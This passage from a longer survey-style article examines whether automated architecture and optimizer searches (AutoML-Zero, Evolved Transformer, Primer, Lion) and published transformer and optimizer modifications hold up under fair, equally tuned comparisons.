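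RegNets improved only modestly on well-tuned manual designs. Trained with the same recipe and using about the same computation, a RegNet had an error rate of 21.4% on ImageNet, compared with 23.2% for ResNet-50. The corresponding RegNet only tied with ResNeXt-101, a larger hand-designed network, at 20.7%. People spotted the patterns and wrote the rules, so the experiment is better evidence of how performance varies across designs than of what an automated search could do on its own.

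### Smooth slopes and a fractal edge

The two benchmarks train every design with the same recipe, so their landscapes show only the effects of changing the architecture. *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models* (Huang and Li, 2023) mapped more than 1,500 landscapes, mostly of hyperparameters, covering over 11 million combinations of settings. The models ranged from decision trees to convolutional networks, and two combinations were neighbors if they differed by one step in one setting.

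Most of these landscapes were fairly smooth, with one main peak, and few starting points led to any other local optima. Architecture landscapes, including those of the NAS benchmarks, were also smooth but had considerably more local optima, and Huang and Li expected them to need search methods adapted to them. White and colleagues' results suggest that restarting a simple hill climb may often be enough, at least when the scores are accurate.

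Huang and Li also found that small changes make less difference near the best settings. A search that improves step by step and stops early therefore loses little, but the remaining differences are easily lost in noise. When they trained models on only a tenth of the data, the settings usually ranked much as they did with all the data, with a median correlation above 0.85.

*The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) found a far less orderly pattern at a much finer scale. Sohl-Dickstein trained a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units and varied two learning rates, one for each layer of weights. Training settled down with some pairs of rates, while the loss grew out of control with others. He mapped the outcomes on grids of 4,096 by 4,096 points, nearly 17 million training runs per image, and zoomed in on the boundary between success and failure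 by doubling the magnification about 50 times.

The boundary stayed intricate over more than ten orders of magnitude in all six versions of the experiment. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), a follow-up that describes fractal-like boundaries in transformers, reports that the six boundaries from the earlier experiment had estimated fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein compares training to the calculation behind the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal. Each applies one formula repeatedly, and a tiny change in a setting can decide whether the numbers stay bounded.

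Even a simple loss function can have a fractal trainability boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple loss functions and found that the boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, or no longer shaped like a plain bowl.

Sohl-Dickstein found fractal structure only at the boundary, in regions he had picked by hand, and he points out that other parts of the boundary are not fractal. The fractal structure still matters for search because the best hyperparameters usually lie close to the boundary, where training becomes unstable. A method that follows tiny differences in the learning rate can move in useless directions there. Someone who tries a few widely spaced values will probably see a gentle slope with a sudden drop at the end. Huang and Li likewise found smoothness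 on coarse grids. Hill-climbing on hyperparameters therefore seems workable with sensibly sized steps, at some distance from the boundary.

The evidence on architectures may not extend to other tasks or wider spaces. Nearly all of it comes from small image-classification tasks, and the landscape can change with the task. Huang and Li found that the NAS-Bench-201 landscape differed considerably on problems from biomechanics and computational physics. They left out transformers and large language models because mapping them would have taken too much computation. The spaces are also narrow, and experts chose their parts. Most designs in NAS-Bench-101 exceed 90% accuracy, so a hill-climbing search gets a useful score almost anywhere it starts, whereas most programs assembled from basic mathematical operations don't learn anything.

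## What if the search starts from basic operations?

Search may look easy in spaces such as NAS-Bench-101 and RegNet only because experts had already chosen useful parts. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed most of that help by searching for complete learning algorithms, including the training method, using only operations that people typically learn by high school.

### Learning algorithms made of arithmetic

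An AutoML-Zero candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup fills a small memory with starting values, Predict calculates a prediction from an input, and Learn adjusts the memory using the correct answer. Each instruction applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list contains no network layers and no derivatives, so a program that trains by following the gradient must include instructions for calculating it. To score a program, the computer runs Setup once, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on new examples.

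The search method is evolutionary. In each cycle it deletes the oldest program in a population, draws several others at random, copies the best of them and mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one argument of an instruction, or rewrites a whole function at random. All but the last are small changes, so the method resembles many hill-climbing searches run in parallel.

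To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues set simple tasks in which the answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers (linear data) or a weighted sum plus a constant (affine data). They drew random programs and counted those with a lower error than a hand-designed reference. They then ran evolution for the same total number of trials. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the third.

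| What the search had to find | Random programs per acceptable one | Evolution's success rate, relative to random search | Programs per success with evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn function, linear data | 10^6 | 2.9 | 340,000 |
| Whole algorithm, linear data | 10^7 | 5.6 | 1.8 million |
| Learn function, affine data | 10^9 | 150 | 6.7 million |
| Whole algorithm, affine data | 10^12 | 23,000 | 43 million |

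From the easiest task to the hardest, acceptable programs become a million times rarer, but evolution needs only about 125 times as many trials. Suppose a program needs six particular instructions, and a random draw gets each one right with probability 1/100. A random program is then right once in 100^6 = 10^12 trials. If each right instruction raised the score by itself, a search could fix them one at a time in about 6 × 100 = 600 trials. In the experiments, evolution needed 43 million trials on the hardest task, which is between these extremes. This suggests that partly right programs often score better than wrong ones, but that many necessary steps don't raise the score. Each evolutionary run tried only 10,000 programs, so about one run in 4,300 succeeded on that task.

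These densities are also too high to apply to the full space, because Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. They note that random search would have found nothing without these restrictions.

### Rediscovering neural networks

For a harder test, Real and colleagues used small neural networks with random weights to generate the answers. Random search no longer found any solution. When the answers came from a single network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into the code. Fixed weights no longer worked when the program had to match many networks, such as 100. Evolution then produced a program that calculates the output of a two-layer network and trains it by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient one layer at a time. The search was still limited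 to the operations that such a network needs.

The most open experiment began with empty programs and allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn. The tasks were to tell apart two classes of small pictures, which the researchers had compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers each. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores, each able to test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. In *AutoML-Zero*, a blog post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) report that linear models with fixed weights appeared first, followed by a flawed version of gradient descent. Later mutations corrected the flaw and added refinements. Each stage scored better than the one before, so evolution could reach programs that random search could not.

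The best program combines several known techniques. It adds a random vector u to the input x to get a = x + u, subtracts it to get b = x − u, and bases its prediction on aᵀWb, where W is the weight matrix. It also scales the gradient to a fixed length and predicts with the sum of the weights from all training steps, which in classification has the same effect as averaging them. On uncompressed CIFAR-10 images it reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network that Real and colleagues had tuned with the same total computation. It also did better than the network on three other image datasets.

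Only 13 of 20 such experiments produced a program that beat the hand-designed network on held-out tasks, and that network was far simpler than the image classifiers of 2020. Real and Liang acknowledged that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". These results are better evidence that a search can rediscover some of what researchers had already found than that it can go beyond them.

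### The human choices that remained

AutoML-Zero reduces human guidance but does not remove it. The list of operations includes a step function that returns 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. The rediscovered backpropagation code uses this function as the derivative of ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. People also divided programs into Setup, Predict and Learn, and wrote the loop that feeds in the examples. Because the loop supplies one example at a time, the search could not find techniques that work on batches, such as batch normalization. Programs also had no loops of their own, so a deep network would have needed a separate discovery for each layer.

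The choice of tasks also matters, because crude programs must score above chance before small improvements can show. Tasks influence which techniques appear, too. In further experiments, Real and colleagues started evolution from the rediscovered two-layer network. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which helps prevent overfitting, but none of 30 runs did with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs developed a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times as long.

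Some programs also needed manual repair before they could work on larger pictures. One program set its learning rate to the length of a vector because the two happened to match on the search tasks. The researchers had to find such lines and replace them with tunable constants.

### Starting from the transformer

AutoML-Zero could try so many programs because each took less than a millisecond to test on average. Even small language models take hours to test, and most searches for better ones have started from a design that already works.

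So, Liang and Le (2019), in *The Evolved Transformer*, searched for a better translation network. Their space was much less basic than AutoML-Zero's, since it contained ready-made attention and convolution layers, but it still allowed about 7.3 × 10^115 designs. They made sure that it could express the transformer exactly, so that evolution could begin with copies of it. They also ran the same search from random designs, three times each way. In perplexity, where lower is better, the best designs averaged as follows:

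- search starting from the transformer: 4.50
- the transformer itself: 4.75
- search starting from random designs: 5.23

The searches from random designs thus used up their budget without getting back to the transformer's level.

The main search then tried 15,000 designs on 270 TPUs. Most were trained only briefly, because a design had to beat a rising threshold to be trained further. Judging by the transformer's training speed, the search took about 3.7 chip-years. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost at up to $150,000. It describes a search that uses the gradient, as DARTS does, and costs about $1,250 per run.

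The resulting design, the Evolved Transformer, improved translation quality only modestly. BLEU scores measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. In English-to-German translation, the score rose by 0.7 points for a network with 7 million weights and by 0.2 points for one with about 210 million. At one intermediate size, the Evolved Transformer matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights.

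*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) went closer to basic operations. It searched for the repeated block of a language model among programs built from simple functions such as addition, logarithm and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these functions, although a program could construct it from them. Of random programs as long as the transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Small trial searches showed that starting from random programs was infeasible, so the main search started from the transformer. It tested about 25,000 programs at an average of 1.1 hours each, or about three years on a single chip.

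Two changes account for most of Primer's improvement. One squares the output of the ReLU function. The other adds small convolutions to the attention layer, which mix information from neighboring positions in the text. At 500 million weights, Primer matched the quality of a standard transformer, Google's T5, with 4.2 times less computation. At 1.9 billion weights, it needed a third of the transformer's computation.

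Evolution also left changes in the program that did nothing, such as multiplying intermediate results by −1.12, and one that generally made results worse. Testing each modification separately let So and colleagues identify the two useful changes. Both are simple enough to add to an existing transformer, so a large improvement was only a few changes away from a design engineers already used.

### Optimizers, grammars and learning rules

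The same approach has produced a new optimizer. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search through short optimizer programs, starting from AdamW, a widely used optimizer that divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The search led to Lion, a simpler rule that uses only a sign, plus or minus, to set the direction of each weight's change. Lion reportedly reduced training computation up to fivefold on a large image dataset and up to twofold for language models. However, its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and it was smaller when each training step used few examples.

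The search used smaller models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, points out that whether a rule found this way works at full scale depends on how closely the search tasks resemble full-scale training. The reported gains for the Evolved Transformer, Primer and Lion also come from their developers, and independent comparisons are a stricter test.

Many random programs in Primer's space fail to train, and one way to avoid this is to restrict how the parts may combine. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (2022) does this with rules like those linguists use for sentences. A context-free grammar starts with a placeholder and has rules for replacing each placeholder with finished parts, more placeholders or both. For example, one rule might replace "module" with two modules in a row, and another might replace it with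 a single convolution. The network is complete when no placeholders remain. To mutate a network, the search can regenerate one part of it with the same rules, which keeps the result within the space.

Ericsson and colleagues used such a grammar in 2024 to build einspace, a search space whose parts split data into branches, combine branches, rearrange data or carry out computations. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) reports that searches in einspace found good classifiers from scratch, and improved established designs such as ResNets when they started from them. A search therefore doesn't always need to start from a working design, although the grammar's rules contain knowledge about how to assemble a network.

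Researchers have also automated part of reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the rule that updates an agent's behavior and predictions after each batch of experience. The rule is itself a neural network. A population of agents learns with it in many environments, and the search uses gradients to adjust the rule's weights so that the agents earn more reward. AutoML-Zero, by contrast, had to try random mutations.

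According to the reader's summary *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), Disco57 outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari video games, with a score of 13.86 averaged over the middle half of the results. It also worked in other games that the search had not used. Disco103, a version discovered in more varied environments, was stronger still. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had trained an earlier rule only in toy environments, and it transferred to Atari with some success.

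### Rare designs and reachable designs

The rarity of good designs limits random search, but small changes can still lead to one if enough of them improve the score along the way. In AutoML-Zero, evolution could find programs after tens of millions of trials that occur only once in a trillion random draws. In Primer's space, most random programs fail, yet a few small changes to the transformer gave a large gain.

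The objection that people made the search easy is therefore right about random search, but only partly right about hill-climbing and evolution.

Starting from a working design helps because it skips the region where nearly everything fails and carries over the results of people's earlier searches. No one has yet tested whether a search could get from basic operations to something as complex as the transformer. The failed searches from random designs do not rule out a path, because they tried thousands of designs, whereas AutoML-Zero could try billions. A trial in Primer's search took roughly ten million times as long as one in AutoML-Zero.

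Searches that start from the transformer also reveal little about designs far from it, since they may end at a nearby local optimum. The Evolved Transformer has new convolutions and branches in the lower part of its blocks, but the upper part is almost identical to the original transformer's.

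## Do published improvements survive a fair comparison?

People have explored designs close to the transformer far more thoroughly than automated searches have. Since 2017, researchers have published many modifications, usually with experiments in which the new version beat the old one. Several teams have tested many modifications under the same conditions, and most of the gains shrank or disappeared. Improvements close to the standard design are therefore probably rarer than the published results suggest.

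### Over forty modifications in one codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) noticed that the most widely used transformers included few of the published modifications. To find out why, they reimplemented more than 40 of these modifications in one codebase, Google's T5 library. Their baseline, which had 223 million weights, was the original transformer except that it normalized the numbers before each layer instead of after it, and its attention layers took account of the distance between words.

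Each variant trained on about 34 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Most variants had about as many weights as the baseline or needed about as many operations. Fedus and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed because they thought a useful improvement should not depend on special settings. They tested each variant on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. To measure how much results varied by chance, they repeated the first eighth of the training five times. The baseline's loss at that point averaged 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

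Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline. Five of those 15 are versions of one idea, the gated activation, in which one set of a layer's outputs scales another. Some of the other improvements were smaller than 0.01 and may be due to chance, since each variant had only one full-length run. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Variant | Weights (millions) | Final loss | Training steps per second |
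|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU (a gated activation) | 223 | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalization) | 223 | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (a richer output layer) | 232 | 1.821 | 2.24 |
| Switch Transformer (many alternative feed-forward layers, one used per token) | 1,100 | 1.758 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 2.053 | 0.88 |

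Fedus and colleagues found that the successful modifications mostly fell into three overlapping groups. Some were minor changes, such as a new activation function or normalization. Some added weights or computation. Others came from the study's codebase, and some of the study's researchers had invented them. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary search had developed from the original transformer, was in none of these groups. It had a higher loss than the baseline, trained 12% more slowly and translated about as well.

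Fixed hyperparameters may have put some designs at a disadvantage, so Fedus and colleagues tried tuning one of them, the Universal Transformer. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and its inventors had reported better results than the standard transformer's. In the first attempt, its loss after an eighth of the training was 2.40, compared with the baseline's 2.182. The researchers then tested 25 configurations with different numbers of repetitions, learning-rate schedules, widths and internal functions. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the better one reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline.

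Tuning therefore closed about 60% of the gap, a large effect for a setting that the main comparison held fixed. But the configurations that worked cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and slightly enlarged the model, which removed much of what made the design distinctive. Tuning this one variant also can't show how much tuning would have helped the others.

Programming mistakes could also have caused some of the failures. Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The team concluded that modifications to the transformer often do not transfer to other codebases and tasks.

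### Nineteen newer modifications

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent. They compared 19 newer modifications or combinations with a baseline of 1.2 billion weights that already contained RMSNorm and SwiGLU, two of the successes of 2021. They trained every design on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, then scored each by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks of skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

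To find the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three random seeds. Its average accuracy was 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They then expressed every other result in standard deviations from the baseline:

z = (accuracy − 48.29) / 0.208

Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between.

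Two standard deviations is roughly the usual 5% threshold, at which a modification that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. With 19 independent tests of such modifications, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%. (The tests here share a baseline, so they are not quite independent.) The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 5% / 19, or about 0.26%. This is roughly three standard deviations.

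Only two of the six gains pass the corrected threshold, compared with five of the six losses. Softpick, which gives words of below-average relevance an attention weight of exactly zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which normalizes before each attention layer but after each feed-forward layer, gained 0.7 points.

Even these two successes are less certain than they appear after the correction, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick with three seeds and ran a test that allows for this uncertainty. They found a 0.53% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference, which is convincing for a single test but does not meet the 0.26% threshold for 19 tests. HybridNorm had only one run at this size,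 and a comparable calculation puts its probability at about 11%.

The researchers then trained 13 of the designs, including the baseline, with 3 billion weights. HybridNorm diverged within the first 3,500 of 44,000 steps with all three seeds. Two other modifications also diverged, but both had done worse than the baseline in the smaller model. Softpick was therefore the only modification that passed the corrected threshold and trained successfully at the larger size.

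The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Sigmoid Attention, which changes how the attention layer turns relevance scores into weights, had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline but an average accuracy 16 points lower, so comparing loss alone would have missed most of the drop in performance. In the 2021 study, however, loss was a fairly good guide, and its correlations with performance on the three tasks after further training ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

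### Reasons for a less bleak reading

Seven of the modifications that finished training at 3 billion weights had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion. All seven beat it again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, most by a larger margin than before. This looks like strong evidence that many of the small gains were real.

The seven gains are weaker evidence than they look, because all seven comparisons share one baseline run. If none of the modifications had any effect, the baseline would still have a 1 in 8 chance of being the worst of the eight runs. With a separate baseline for each comparison, the chance of seven gains would be 1 in 128. Three of the seven modifications also include the same change, QK-Norm, which normalizes two sets of numbers before the attention layer compares them. Still, the smallest gain is about 4.5 times the noise floor measured at 1.2 billion weights. Chance would very rarely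 produce a baseline run bad enough to explain that, unless results are much noisier at 3 billion weights, where nobody measured the noise.

The ranking of the seven changed considerably. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, another gated activation, rose from sixth to first. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the smaller runs could show whether a modification helps, but not which one helps most.

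Their test also disadvantaged designs that need different training settings, because they did not tune any modification individually. LayerScale, one of the clear failures, had improved results in earlier work where its inventors adjusted the training settings to suit it. Hyper-Connections, another clear failure, replaces the single shortcut around each layer with several parallel ones and mixes them before and after the layer. The version they tested had only two shortcuts and left out the mixing before the layer, because the shared code did not allow it, so its poor result is weak evidence about the published design.

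Some modifications were also tested against a stronger baseline than they had been originally. Primer had beaten ordinary transformers with two changes, one of which was a squared activation found by evolutionary search. Here the activation was tested alone against SwiGLU, and it gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights and 0.9 points at 3 billion.

A modification whose result falls within the noise floor may still be useful. Confirming a gain of 0.2 points against this noise takes about nine runs of each design, by the formula 8(σ/d)². Each run at 1.2 billion weights used eight chips for about 16 hours, so a single comparison would need about 2,300 chip-hours. Several of the seven modifications in the middle group may well bring gains of this size that nobody has done enough runs to confirm.

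### Optimizers against a well-tuned rival

Optimizers are a second test, and weak baselines account for much of their claimed progress. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, scales the step for each weight separately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argued that progress on training methods had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare them. It introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each method takes to reach a fixed quality on several tasks, using the same hardware.

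Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. In the main category, each entry could try five hyperparameter settings per task, and the organizers repeated this five times. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned variant of AdamW. In a second category, which allowed no tuning outside the timed run, only one entry beat the baseline, by about 8%.

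No entry reached the target on every task. Distributed Shampoo won, although it was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute its win to consistency. The competition showed a real gain over a strong rival, but the gain varied widely between tasks.

Distributed Shampoo is one of several optimizers that treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Muon is the simplest to describe. It keeps a running average M of the gradient for each weight matrix. Any matrix can be written as

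M = UΣVᵀ

where U and Vᵀ describe a set of independent directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each one. Muon drops Σ and updates the weights along UVᵀ, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a short series of matrix multiplications. SOAP, another optimizer of this type, uses running statistics to rotate the gradient into better-suited directions, and then applies AdamW's scaling there.

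Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many new optimizers had been compared with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, correcting the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast. Papers on many of the new optimizers had reported a speed-up of the same size.

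Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally thoroughly by hill-climbing on their hyperparameters, and counted only drops in loss of more than 0.003 as improvements. To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for different amounts of training data and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the rival:

speed-up = data AdamW needs / data the rival needs

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up over AdamW | Result with equal tuning |
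|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 1.4× | About 1.3× below 0.5 billion weights, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× below 0.5 billion weights, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| MARS | 2× | Less than 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speed-up below 0.5 billion weights |
| Lion | Up to 2× | Close to AdamW, at most 5% slower |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4×. The SOAP paper, which had tuned its AdamW baseline separately, had made the most accurate claim. Lion, the rule that an automated search had discovered, needed a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. (Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training.) Giving both optimizers the same value would therefore have favored one of them. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon still had a slightly lower loss but no longer scored better on benchmarks.

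A second large comparison produced a different ranking. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights. At the largest size, MARS and AdEMAMix, a version of AdamW that adds a slow-moving average of the gradient, did best by a wide margin. Wen and colleagues found only a modest improvement from MARS and did not test AdEMAMix.

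Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of at most about 0.1 million tokens on small models, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which favors methods that average out the noise. The teams also used different learning rates in their larger models.

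Other settings could also reverse a ranking. Semenov and colleagues found that on a model with 720 million weights, SOAP beat AdamW in shorter runs but lost to it in longer ones. When they repeated one of the SOAP team's experiments with settings closer to current practice, AdamW beat SOAP. The original version of Muon did not apply weight decay to its weight matrices, and adding it improved the results considerably.

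### Muon in the largest models

These benchmarks gave developers of large models little reason to give up AdamW. Wen and colleagues even predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Several developers adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the large Chinese language models GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 as trained with it. Kimi K2 reportedly trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jump in its loss.

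Adoption shows that these developers thought the change worthwhile, but measuring the gain requires training the same model with both optimizers. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons at the chip company NVIDIA in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, using models with up to 72 billion weights and up to 3 trillion training tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse.

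Large batches let developers spread training over more chips, so this advantage matters most to those with the largest clusters. Experiments with small batches would not have revealed it. However, Khona and colleagues carried learning rates over from one optimizer to another by matching the typical size of their updates, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such shortcuts can favor one optimizer. SOAP also became unstable with large batches until the NVIDIA team changed how the optimizer estimated its statistics and how often it updated them.

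Smaller developers have adopted Muon on less evidence. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of Portuguese language models, describes a pilot on about 25 billion tokens in which combining Muon with AdamW reduced the step-to-step swings in gradient size by more than half. The team used the combination for its full training. Such a pilot may not predict results at the end of a long run. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that Muon is typically fast only early in training and tends to overshoot near the solution, so switching to AdamW later may give better results.

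### The changes that became standard

Despite these poor odds, today's transformer differs from the 2017 version. Zhao and colleagues list RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary position embeddings and grouped-query attention as standard parts of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The losses in the table below come from Fedus and colleagues.

| Change | What it replaced | Evidence or purpose |
|---|---|---|
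| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | More effective training; already universal by 2021 |
| RMSNorm | A more complex normalization | Loss of 1.821 instead of 1.838, and 5% faster |
| SwiGLU and other gated activations | ReLU | Loss of 1.789 instead of 1.838 for SwiGLU |
| Relative positions, now usually as rotary embeddings | Fixed codes for each word's position | Loss of 1.840 instead of 1.906 for an earlier type of relative position |
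| Grouped-query attention, in which parts of the attention layer share some of their calculations | Separate calculations for each part | Cheaper use of the finished model |
| Mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many feed-forward layers | One feed-forward layer for all tokens | Loss of 1.785 instead of 1.838, with about the same computation but nearly three times the weights |
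| Muon, in some large models | AdamW | 1.1 to 1.4 times faster in small models, and better with very large batches |

Most of these changes replace one part of the network and leave the rest alone, which is the kind of step hill-climbing would take. Even mixture of experts, the largest change to the architecture, keeps the attention layers as they were. Developers also seem to choose changes for reasons other than accuracy, since grouped-query attention became standard because it makes models cheaper to run.

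### Why so few gains hold up

One possible explanation is that the standard transformer is near a local optimum. It was clearly not at one in 2021, because replacing ReLU with SwiGLU lowered the loss by about ten times the noise floor. Once developers had adopted such changes, less remained to gain. In the 2026 comparison, replacing SwiGLU with GeGLU made no measurable difference, and changes that clearly hurt outnumbered those that clearly helped by five to two. But the results at 3 billion weights and the success of Muon suggest that single changes can still help. The hyperparameters also suit the existing design, so some better designs may be reachable only by changing the architecture and the training recipe together.

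For optimizers, the best-supported explanation is weak comparisons in the original papers, since an untuned learning rate alone could create a twofold speed-up. If a team tried ten useless modifications at 1.2 billion weights and published the best, that one would lead by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or 0.3 points. Luck therefore matters less than weak comparisons, because picking lucky runs could explain many tiny gains but not claims that an optimizer halves the compute needed for training. There is less direct evidence about architectures because neither large comparison reran the original experiments with better-tuned baselines.

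Some gains are real but depend on the setting. In the 2021 study, sharing one table of word representations between the transformer's output and the text it had already produced lowered the loss slightly with one method of marking word positions and raised it slightly with another. Batch size and training length changed the ranking of optimizers, and HybridNorm trained well with 24 layers but not with 28. Dependence on the setting would also explain why modifications from the 2021 study's own codebase did well, although their inventors' experience with that code may have helped too.

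The last two explanations overlap, since a hyperparameter that suits one design but not another is both a flaw in the comparison and part of the setting. Together they seem to account for most of the lost gains, with the first becoming more important as the baseline improves. Useful changes near the transformer are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. In 2021, 15 of 51 variants reduced the loss, but people had chosen those variants because they looked promising, so an automated search that tries random changes would presumably succeed less often.

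## Do very different architectures perform alike?

The modifications in those comparisons mostly keep the transformer's attention layers. Architectures that replace attention altogether are much further away in the design space, yet they have often reached similar scores once tuned well and trained on enough data. Some, however, fall behind at larger sizes, and others match transformers on standard benchmarks but are much worse at finding a fact in the text they are given.

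### How information moves between positions

An image or text enters a network as a list of positions, each with its own set of numbers. Architectures differ mainly in how one position gets information from the others.

| Architecture | How a position gets information | Do the mixing weights depend on the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Weighted sum over a few neighbors, so distant information takes many layers to arrive | No |
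| All-MLP network, such as MLP-Mixer | Weighted sum over all positions, with one learned weight for each pair | No |
| Transformer | Weighted sum over all positions (in text generation, all earlier ones) | Yes |
| Recurrent network, such as the LSTM | From a memory of fixed size that the network updates after each token | Yes |
| State-space or linear-attention network | From a memory of fixed size, with a simpler update that chips can calculate for many tokens at once | Usually |

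Convolution is built on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, and *ConvNets vs. Transformers* (2021) describes this as a handicap for modeling links between distant parts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, without that built-in assumption.

Linear attention is easiest to understand as a change to ordinary attention. Both calculate three lists of numbers for each token: a key k, a value v and a query q. Ordinary attention stores every key and value, compares the current query with all the keys, and mixes the values according to the match. Linear attention instead adds each pair to a single matrix S and reads from that:

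S_t = α S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ  and  output = S_t q_t

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and makes old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate version, first looks up what the memory returns for a key and then writes only the correction. Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models, which have a related update rule.

The memory S stays the same size however long the text is, so each new token takes the same amount of computation. With ordinary attention, the stored keys and values grow with the text, and the computation for training grows with the square of its length. Developers want to replace attention mainly to save this memory and computation.

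### Recurrent networks and image generators in 2017

The oldest of these comparisons covered only recurrent networks. In 2017 the LSTM was the usual network for text, but papers had reported much better results for newer recurrent designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used an automatic tuner in the same way on the LSTM and two newer designs: the recurrent highway network and the design that Zoph and Le's controller had found on Penn Treebank. All the networks in the table had 24 to 28 million weights. Lower perplexity is better.

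| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, after tuning | WikiText-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Zoph and Le's searched design | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

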